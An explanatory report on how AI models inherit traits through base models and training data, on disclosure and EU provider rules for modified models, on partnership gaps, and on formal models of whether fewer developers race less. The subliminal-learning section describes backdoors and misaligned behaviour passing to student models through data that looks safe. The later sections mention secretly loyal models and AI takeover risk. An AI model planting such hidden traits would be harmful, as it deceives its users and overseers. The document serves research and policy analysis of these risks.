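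Suppose researchers discover that a base model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Its developer can publish a warning, but people who use an app built on the model have no reason to think the warning concerns them. The company that sells the app may not realize that its product may be affected either. If a hundred products use the same base model, all of them may have the flaw.

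### How models pass on hidden traits

The simplest way for a model to inherit a flaw is through the parameters of its base model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025), so flaws in the base model will often survive it. Safeguards are less durable, and the House committee reported that anyone could strip them from a leading Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

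Models can also pick up traits from training data that seems to have nothing to do with those traits. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first described it, found it in several of OpenAI's models and in Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

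1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

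Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves.

But the effect was fragile. The student had trained with a standing instruction identifying it as Qwen. When the team removed this instruction before asking about animals, the student chose the wolf only 12.9% of the time. The result also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The preference was weak or absent if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way for models to pass on behaviour.

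*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reached a more worrying conclusion. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small research models, and got a preference for an animal to transfer even when they retrained the whole student. They also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. For each pairing, they counted the runs in which the student favoured the animal more than any control student did. The control students had learned from unbiased teachers.

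| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 points |

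For models with different starting parameters and data order, such runs would rarely have exceeded about 2% by chance, so the 19% is a real effect. The effect is usually tiny, though the largest increase was 61 points. A shared base therefore makes transfer much stronger, but transfer can happen without one.

Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes its own text and the teacher scores every possible next word. The method transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some much larger than the Pythia models in the table. This may be the more relevant result, because developers increasingly train commercial models this way.

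The trait transferred here, a fondness for bears, is harmless, and it is unclear how well these results carry over to dangerous traits in frontier models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after so much training that the student's language got worse. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could become misaligned by learning from a misaligned teacher, even if every example in its training data looked safe.

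Reading through the data may not catch the problem. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden traits can survive when someone paraphrases the teacher model's text. A useful lineage record would therefore have to list the models that produced a model's training data as well as its base model. A developer that found a backdoor in one model could then check the models trained on that model's output, starting with those that share its base.

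### The Chinese model inside Cursor

A company can easily release a model without mentioning that it was built on another company's. In March 2026, the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought that August, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor presented the model as its own and didn't mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

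A developer uncovered the omission within hours. VentureBeat reported that the developer, known as Fynn, routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and found the model's identifier in plain text. In a March 20 statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor, confirmed that its model was built on Kimi, and said Cursor used Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, then conceded that leaving Kimi out of the announcement "was a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

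Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, is much more open. It names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor trained it further on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor chose the base for its speed and its scores on tests of predicting Cursor's own code, coding knowledge, and keeping track of a program's state. None of these tests would reveal a backdoor. During reinforcement learning, Cursor watched for odd behaviour and corrected some, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

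Nobody has shown that Kimi made Composer 2 unsafe, and Moonshot had no complaint about how Cursor used its model. But Cursor's customers learned what they were using because of a curious programmer and a supplier that was proud of its work. A company that renamed the identifier and used a quieter supplier might have kept the secret much longer.

Composer 2.5, released in May, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The House committees examined Cursor's maker, Anysphere, along with Airbnb and DoorDash, in a seven-month investigation. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

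The investigation also showed why tracing models through payments doesn't work. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Yet Airbnb's customized Qwen models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months.

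The two committee chairs want American companies to stop relying on Chinese AI, and their report treats a Chinese origin as a danger in itself. But tracing poses the same problem for a model from any country. The committees also believe that major Chinese developers trained their models on outputs harvested from American ones. If that were true of a model like Kimi, a full record of Composer 2's origins would include American models.

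### When a modifier becomes the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission compares the computing power that went into the modification (m) with the amount that went into the original model (C). The modifier becomes the provider if

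m > C/3

Engineers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Suppose an insurer takes a model that needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and spends 10²² FLOP teaching it to handle claims. The threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 200 times what the insurer used, so the original developer remains the provider of the model. The insurer may still have separate duties for the claims system it builds around the model.

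Cursor is well over the threshold. handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total computing behind Composer 2.5. The remaining 15% went into Kimi, so m is about 5.7 times C, or 17 times the threshold. For Composer 2, a Cursor executive put the base's share at about a quarter, which makes m about three times C. Cursor may count computing differently from the Commission, but even for Composer 2, its ratio of m to C would have to be about nine times too high for the true figure to fall below the threshold.

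A modifier that becomes the provider is responsible only for its changes. It has to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a modification can push a model over that threshold. If training the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier added three times as much, the modification alone would use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

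Modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much computing went into the original model have to use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. These fallbacks are usually lower than the true threshold. For the insurer's base model, the fallback would be 60 times lower, which gives modifiers a good reason to ask where their model came from.

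The rule has two weaknesses. First, it applies to each modifier separately. If two companies in turn each add 30% of the base's computing, neither becomes the provider, although together they have added almost twice the amount that would make a single company the provider. Second, computing is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars uses far less computing than the threshold but could do more harm than a month of training on tax law. The Commission could still hold such a modifier responsible, because the one-third test is only indicative. The guidelines aren't binding either, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

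An original developer can also avoid being the provider by clearly forbidding the use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the provider. This protects developers from customers who ignore their terms, but it could leave a small app maker responsible for a model it cannot test.

### What partnership terms leave open

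Partners divide the work on a model by contract. Competition authorities have studied several of these deals for their effects on rivals, but much less is public about how partners divide responsibility for safety.

The current terms between OpenAI and Microsoft date from April 27, 2026. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI can sell them through other clouds too. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, according to OpenAI.

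These published terms cover money, licenses and cloud computing, but not who tests a model, who can withdraw it, who reports incidents or who pays for harm. The full contract may specify all of this, but customers and regulators can't rely on clauses they haven't seen.

The most troubling gap is that a developer may be unable to withdraw a dangerous model from other companies' products. If OpenAI discovered that a model helps people make weapons and removed it from ChatGPT, Microsoft, which has a license to OpenAI's models, might still be running it in its own products. Unless the contract obliges Microsoft to stop, OpenAI could only ask it to. EU law helps a little, because OpenAI is the provider of the models it develops and Microsoft is responsible for the systems it builds with them. The Commission could order both to act, but it would have to know that Microsoft was using the model.

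Anthropic's largest cloud partners, Amazon and Google, are also investors. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google owned 14% in early 2025 but had no voting rights or board seats, according to court documents that the *New York Times* obtained. Both companies sell access to Claude through their own clouds. Anthropic trains and tests the models and can withdraw them, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced it to. A cloud company can stop sales of a model only on its own cloud.

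Reporting incidents is harder to arrange. Amazon has told users of Bedrock, its service for AI models, that the companies whose models it hosts can't see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Many businesses want this privacy. But if a criminal used Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic, which understands the model best, might see nothing. Amazon would see the activity but wouldn't know whether the model was behaving unusually, so each company could reasonably expect the other to report the incident.

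People who are harmed often sue everyone involved and leave the courts to divide the blame. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued both OpenAI and Microsoft. The Associated Press reported that the suit accuses Microsoft of approving a 2024 release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If a court accepted that argument, a partner that reviews releases could be easier to sue than one that doesn't. Partners might then avoid joint reviews, which would be bad for safety. They could reduce this risk by publishing a short statement for each model that names the company responsible for testing, withdrawal and incident reports.

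### Testing and certifying a model's ancestry

Outsiders can sometimes check for themselves where a company's model came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* proposes giving the same prompts to the company's model, its possible ancestor and a group of unrelated models. If the company's model matches the ancestor's answers much more often than the unrelated models do, it is probably a descendant.

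Suppose unrelated models choose the same next word as the ancestor on 30% of prompts, and the suspect does so on 45 out of 100. An unrelated model would match that often by chance about once in a thousand tries. This is strong evidence of descent if the investigator had only one ancestor in mind. An investigator who compares the suspect with a thousand possible ancestors should expect about one such match by chance, and would need a stricter test.

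*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training examples to test whether another model derives from it. Language models memorize recent examples better than early ones. Because developers shuffle their data at random, chance is an unlikely explanation if a suspect model consistently recalls examples from late in the ancestor's training better than earlier ones. But only someone with a record of the order can run the test, and that is usually the ancestor's developer.

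*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary written answers from the suspect model. It still needs detailed access to the ancestor model, which is easy to get if that model is open-weight. It also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect the test questions or change its answers to them. This assumption is reasonable if a company forgot to name its supplier, but not if it is hiding the supplier.

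Two models may look alike because one descends from the other or because both descend from a third. Tests that rely on fine-tuning making only small changes may become less reliable after heavy retraining, such as Cursor's. The table of Pythia results suggests that a student from a different model family can pick up a little of its teacher's preference without sharing any of its parameters, so a test that looks for copied parameters would miss this influence.

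Certification starts from the developer's records instead. Each company in a chain could sign a statement that lists its base model, its data, any models that produced that data, and a digital fingerprint of the finished parameters. The fingerprint would prove that the model in use is the one in the statement, but not that the statement is complete. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a stronger check, in which a developer gives an auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor can rerun parts of the training from one saved copy to see whether they produce the next. This would make a false history much harder to invent, but the developer would have to show the auditor some of its most valuable secrets.

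### Whether a single owner makes lineage clearer

Putting every step under one owner would solve some of these problems, because the owner would have all the training logs, could order every unit to stop using a faulty model, and would have no partner to blame. EU law supports this to some extent. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep the documentation up to date throughout, and the one-third threshold doesn't apply.

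But the owner's knowledge wouldn't automatically reach anyone else. When several companies build a model, outsiders may learn who was involved from contracts, licenses or suppliers. Moonshot confirmed Kimi's role in Composer 2 within days because it wanted the credit. A department within a single company would have no reason to announce that another department had used its model.

SpaceX could soon face this problem. Faisal reported that Cursor and SpaceX had been working together on the Grok models since the purchase. Grok Build, the renamed Cursor, offers several open-weight models alongside models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo. If SpaceX stopped offering all Chinese models, it could truthfully say it had phased them out. But if it had used Composer 2.5 to write training data for a new Grok model, that model would still have learned from a descendant of Kimi, and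 no invoice or license would show it.

There is no public evidence that SpaceX has done this. A regulator could ask for a list of every model whose output was used to train Grok, then rerun a sample of the training to check the list. Before the purchase, the regulator would have had to ask two companies and could have compared their answers.

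## Whether fewer developers would race less

When one AI developer buys another, the remaining developers each have one fewer competitor. If developers cut corners mainly because they fear a rival will overtake them, they might all become more careful. This benefit would come from a concentrated market, not from the size of any one company.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). As with the earlier pledges to pause, however, competitors may not follow a developer that slows down. Researchers have used several formal models to examine how much this problem depends on the number of developers.

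### Teams that trade safety for speed

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

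A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

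s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams because the formula multiplies the two. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would take full precautions, while two bitter rivals would have a 50% chance of disaster. The danger falls as μ, the importance of talent relative to cutting corners, increases.

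Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. With a μ of 1, the chance follows the usual pattern and rises from 56% to 72%. If every team knows every capability, adding teams always increases the danger, because the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is, and the runner-up tends to be closer when there are more teams.

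Armstrong and colleagues' model has one race, one winner and one decision per team. The teams differ only in capability, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts all of them equally. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, but a merged team in their model is no more capable than any other, whereas a real merger usually combines two companies' staff and chips.

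### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates the cost of slowing down. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's earlier model, capability research competes with safety research and customers for computing power. A catastrophe caused by any developer's AI destroys the value of every developer.

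Delay has a benefit and a cost. Safety researchers have longer to learn, but people spend more months exposed to dangerous systems. Let V be the net fall in hazard if every developer takes one month longer. Hazard is risk added up over time, so 1% a month for a year comes to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A developer accepts a month's delay only if

V ≥ N × r + k × (N − 1) × P / (P + N × B)

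- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the percentage of value a developer loses by receiving its profits a month later.
- k measures how much a head start helps. At 7.5%, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08.
- P is the prize, the extra value that goes to whichever developer becomes the commercial leader.
- B is what each developer's business is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize.

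The right-hand side is the hurdle. For example, with three equal developers, a prize worth 3B and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so its expected value is 2B. If one developer alone takes a month longer, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected value by 0.05B, or 2.5%. Discounting for the month's delay reduces it by another 0.25%, so the hurdle is 2.75%.

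When only one of the three slows down, the industry's hazard falls by a third of V, so the delay is worthwhile only if V is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

| Developers | N × r | Part due to the prize | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
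| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | None | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximizes their joint value. No developer can get ahead of the others under this rule, so the prize no longer gives them a reason to go faster.

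These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% for three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose k so that three developers would use half their computing for capability research. The row for three developers is therefore assumed, and only the other rows are results.

The effect is smaller if the assumed risk is lower. If three racing developers have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no value of k makes three developers stop at half their computing, because their impatience and the small share of the danger each one considers would already push them past that point.

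The number of developers may also matter less than the value of a lead, k. With three developers, halving k lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer would bring. Leads might become less valuable without any merger if customers could easily switch to a later, safer model.

### What changes the result

Gan's main version divides the same total hazard among the developers, however many there are. This isolates their incentives, but each additional developer is presumably another place where something can go wrong. In an alternative version, each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. Gan's formula then gives a hurdle that peaks at 8.3% for three developers and falls to 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The hurdle falls because, with many rivals, each developer has only a small chance of the prize, and an extra month of speed improves that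 chance less. Total risk still rises with each additional developer up to five, because each adds hazard.

If every developer published its capability research immediately, all of them would advance together and none could get ahead, which would remove the incentive to race. Each developer's work would also add to a danger they all faced in full, so the hurdle would drop to 0.25%, as under a common rule. But real companies would publish late and keep some research private. Foreign developers, which Gan leaves out, would also read the findings.

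Developers would partly offset higher safety spending by racing faster. If all three spent 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, at the expense of customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, which calls for safety controls but sets no limit on speed. If safety research became more productive, developers would similarly lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit by racing faster.

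A shared rule on speed has by far the largest effect, but limiting capability research to 0.06% of computing almost halts it. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best version would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than with two racing developers.

Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three slowed to 0.06%, the others would cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. Such restraint may be more effective when there are fewer rivals. Gan finds that when one of N developers slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times B. This condition is always met with two developers, but the prize must exceed 3B with three and 8B with four.

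All of this assumes that safety researchers learn something useful during the extra months. If they learn nothing, delay only prolongs the exposure to risk. In that case, neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow development in Gan's model.

### When two developers slow down unaided

Developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm's top speed is 1. The safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

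A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b. Suppose the hazard h is the same at any level above the threshold. What the firms do then depends on two cutoffs:

- If h is below (1 − g) × (a − b), they cannot keep to the threshold's pace, and racing is the stable outcome.
- If h is between that value and (1 − g) × a, racing and keeping pace with the threshold are both stable.
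- If h is above (1 − g) × a, keeping pace remains stable and constant racing doesn't.

Suppose a is 40% a year, b is 30% and g is one half. If both firms race, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than if both keep to the threshold, so they will accept a hazard below 5%. If the hazard is between 5% and 20%, both would prefer to slow down together. But a firm whose rival is determined to race would give up 20 points of growth by slowing, so it races too. Above 20%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

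In the middle range, the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other. Two firms with the same technology and the same danger could race because each expects the other to, or hold back because each expects restraint. An announcement like Amodei's could change the outcome if other developers believe it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when they go on sale, months after the rival built them. A firm could then race unnoticed for those months and keep the lead it gained. In the middle range, the firms can hold back only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside a developer, could shorten it.

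Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response helps keep both firms slow. The second model is closer to today's industry, where developers release several models a year.

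Laboratory games also suggest that players react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move takes a company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5, but unsafe moves raise the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned. A setback ruins only the company that took the risk, so the game leaves out the shared danger that the formal models mainly address.

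Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so their results can't show whether restraint would survive a third. A third firm would probably make restraint more fragile, since each firm would have two rivals to watch and either could start a race.

### Whether a merger removes a racer

The effect of a merger depends on what happens to the resources of the company that disappears. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two also removes the third developer's chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a merger, because it keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more or fewer firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks.

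Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A merger has the opposite effect because the two firms no longer compete with each other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, the firms expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer. This gives some support to the argument that more money makes AI development safer, but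 only in a market that is already concentrated.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, doubt that total resources would stay fixed. A few companies with little competition would earn higher profits than many competing companies, and could spend them on larger models. They could also use their buying power to get chips and talented staff on better terms. But a company with market power tends to charge more and sell less, and lower use would mean fewer accidents and less misuse.

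Gan's equations give an idea of how much faster a merged company could be. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power. Suppose two of the three developers pool their computing and still spend half of it on capability research. Their takeoff period of T months is then the solution to

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / √2

which is 14.4 months instead of 18. The merged company would have a 57% chance of beating the remaining developer to the prize. It could use the lead to slow down instead, but nothing in the merger itself would make it do so.

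Some mergers don't reduce the number of developers racing. SpaceX wasn't training frontier models before it merged with xAI, so the deal left the number of frontier developers unchanged and gave one of them a richer owner. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, it may only have moved a competing team to a new employer. People can also leave a merged company to start another, just as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Two teams may also keep competing for chips and promotion after their companies merge.

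A merger is most likely to slow the race if it joins two close rivals that would both have stayed at the frontier and the combined company ends one of their programmes. It is least likely to do so if a wealthy outsider buys a developer that was running out of money. The purchase might improve the developer's safety practice while keeping it in a race it would otherwise have left.

### When many users rely on few models

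Having fewer developers also means that more people depend on each model. Suppose four hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all four hospitals have one in the same year is 1 in 160,000. If all four use the same model, that chance is 1 in 20. The average number of faults per hospital is the same, but when the shared model has a fault, no hospital is left to take the others' patients.

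Vipra and Korinek describe several ways such a failure could spread. Other companies' products could inherit a model's errors, or an attacker could tamper with its training data. A developer could also cut off businesses that have built everything around its model.

Errors can do harm even when no system fails. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, anyone it wrongly rejects may be unable to find a job.

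But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so having several developers protects users less than the hospital example suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely AI forecasters' errors matched. The correlation (ρ) was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is roughly

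n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. By the same formula, models from four developers are worth about 1.8, from three about 1.7 and from two about 1.4. Going from four developers to three reduces diversity only slightly, while going from two to one removes all the remaining diversity.

Even these figures may be too generous. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because their developers used much of the same internet text. At a correlation of 0.8, three models are equivalent to only about 1.15 independent ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones may not be more diverse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models made more similar errors, as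 did models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate diversity, and that auditors should compare how models behave.

These studies measured wrong answers, mostly on forecasts and tests. Security flaws, outages and withdrawals may be less correlated, because they depend on each company's own systems and decisions. Having several developers probably protects better against those problems than against wrong answers.

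### Fewer checks and more power

Rival developers employ many of the people best able to spot dangerous work at another laboratory. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists several ways competition can improve safety. Competitors examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and try to win customers who want safer products. With fewer developers, fewer people outside any one company have both the skill and the motive to expose its dangerous work.

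But as with hospitals, competition may mainly protect the aspects of safety that customers can see. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives unsafe advice, but they can't see that its developer skipped a test for sabotage.

Having fewer developers also leaves power over advanced AI with fewer people. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of frontier developers with the US president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Harm from a chief executive's decision to release a model would come more slowly and through other people's misuse, but it could also affect millions. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and a similar worry about leaving such decisions to one person now applies to AI companies.

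Merging four developers into one would leave fewer people able to release a dangerous model. But the remaining chief executive would have far more power than any of the four had, and no comparable rival. Forethought is most concerned that a small group could use exclusive access to the best AI to seize control of a country. Someone might also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, which would be easier to hide if no other developer had the expertise to detect it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government.

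These dangers are speculative, and none of the formal models includes them. In Gan's model, a monopolist would take all of the danger into account and have no competitors, so its hurdle would be 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. That result assumes the monopolist is a business that wants to survive and make money. It doesn't cover cases where the people in charge want something else, or where they are wrong about the danger and nobody can correct them.

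### The debate over a single Western project

Some people want governments to combine the most advanced AI work in one project. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, Gibbons reports. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, though his aim was to take AI away from a few rich owners rather than to win a race.

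A single Western project would end most racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce that racing without a merger. Forethought's note therefore compares a single project with several well-regulated developers, which makes the single project's advantage look smaller than it would if compared with today's industry.

A single project could be more or less secure than several separate companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target and might face more serious attacks sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

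Forethought considers some ways to limit the project's power. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, which would keep prices down and spread access. The law could restrict its lobbying and investments, and require it to be open about what its AI can do. But a powerful project might persuade the government to drop these policies, while a company can't so easily get rid of real competitors.

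Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, and guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Which option people prefer depends largely on whether they think a loss of control over AI or a seizure of power is more likely. If racing developers have a 75% chance of losing control of their AI, as in Gan's main scenario, a monopoly with poor checks might still be safer. If the chance is 5%, a seizure of power could easily be the larger danger.

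A government project could run alongside private developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more cautious, according to UChicago Harris. This arrangement would keep some independent checks, but it would add a competitor unless the government bought or closed an existing one. Governments could also build AGI jointly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, which would address competition from foreign rivals. A Western project would leave that competition in place.

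### Whether rivals abroad cancel the gain

Gan's model can give a rough idea of how much foreign rivals matter if an equally capable foreign developer counts as one more competitor.

| Developers at home | Chance of catastrophe with no foreign rival | Chance of catastrophe with one equal foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 75% | 81% |
| Two | 53% | 75% |
| One | 6% | 53% |

In this scenario, merging three domestic developers into one lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if there is no foreign rival, but by only 28 if there is one capable rival abroad. Merging them into two lowers it very little.

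Racing is worst between equal rivals. Forethought points out that pooling Western computing might lengthen the lead over China, which would let the Western project slow down when the danger was greatest. Gan's equations support this only in part. With two developers and the same prize, a one-year lead cuts the leader's gain from an extra month of speed by about a third but raises the follower's gain by about a tenth, so the follower has slightly more reason to race than if the two were level.

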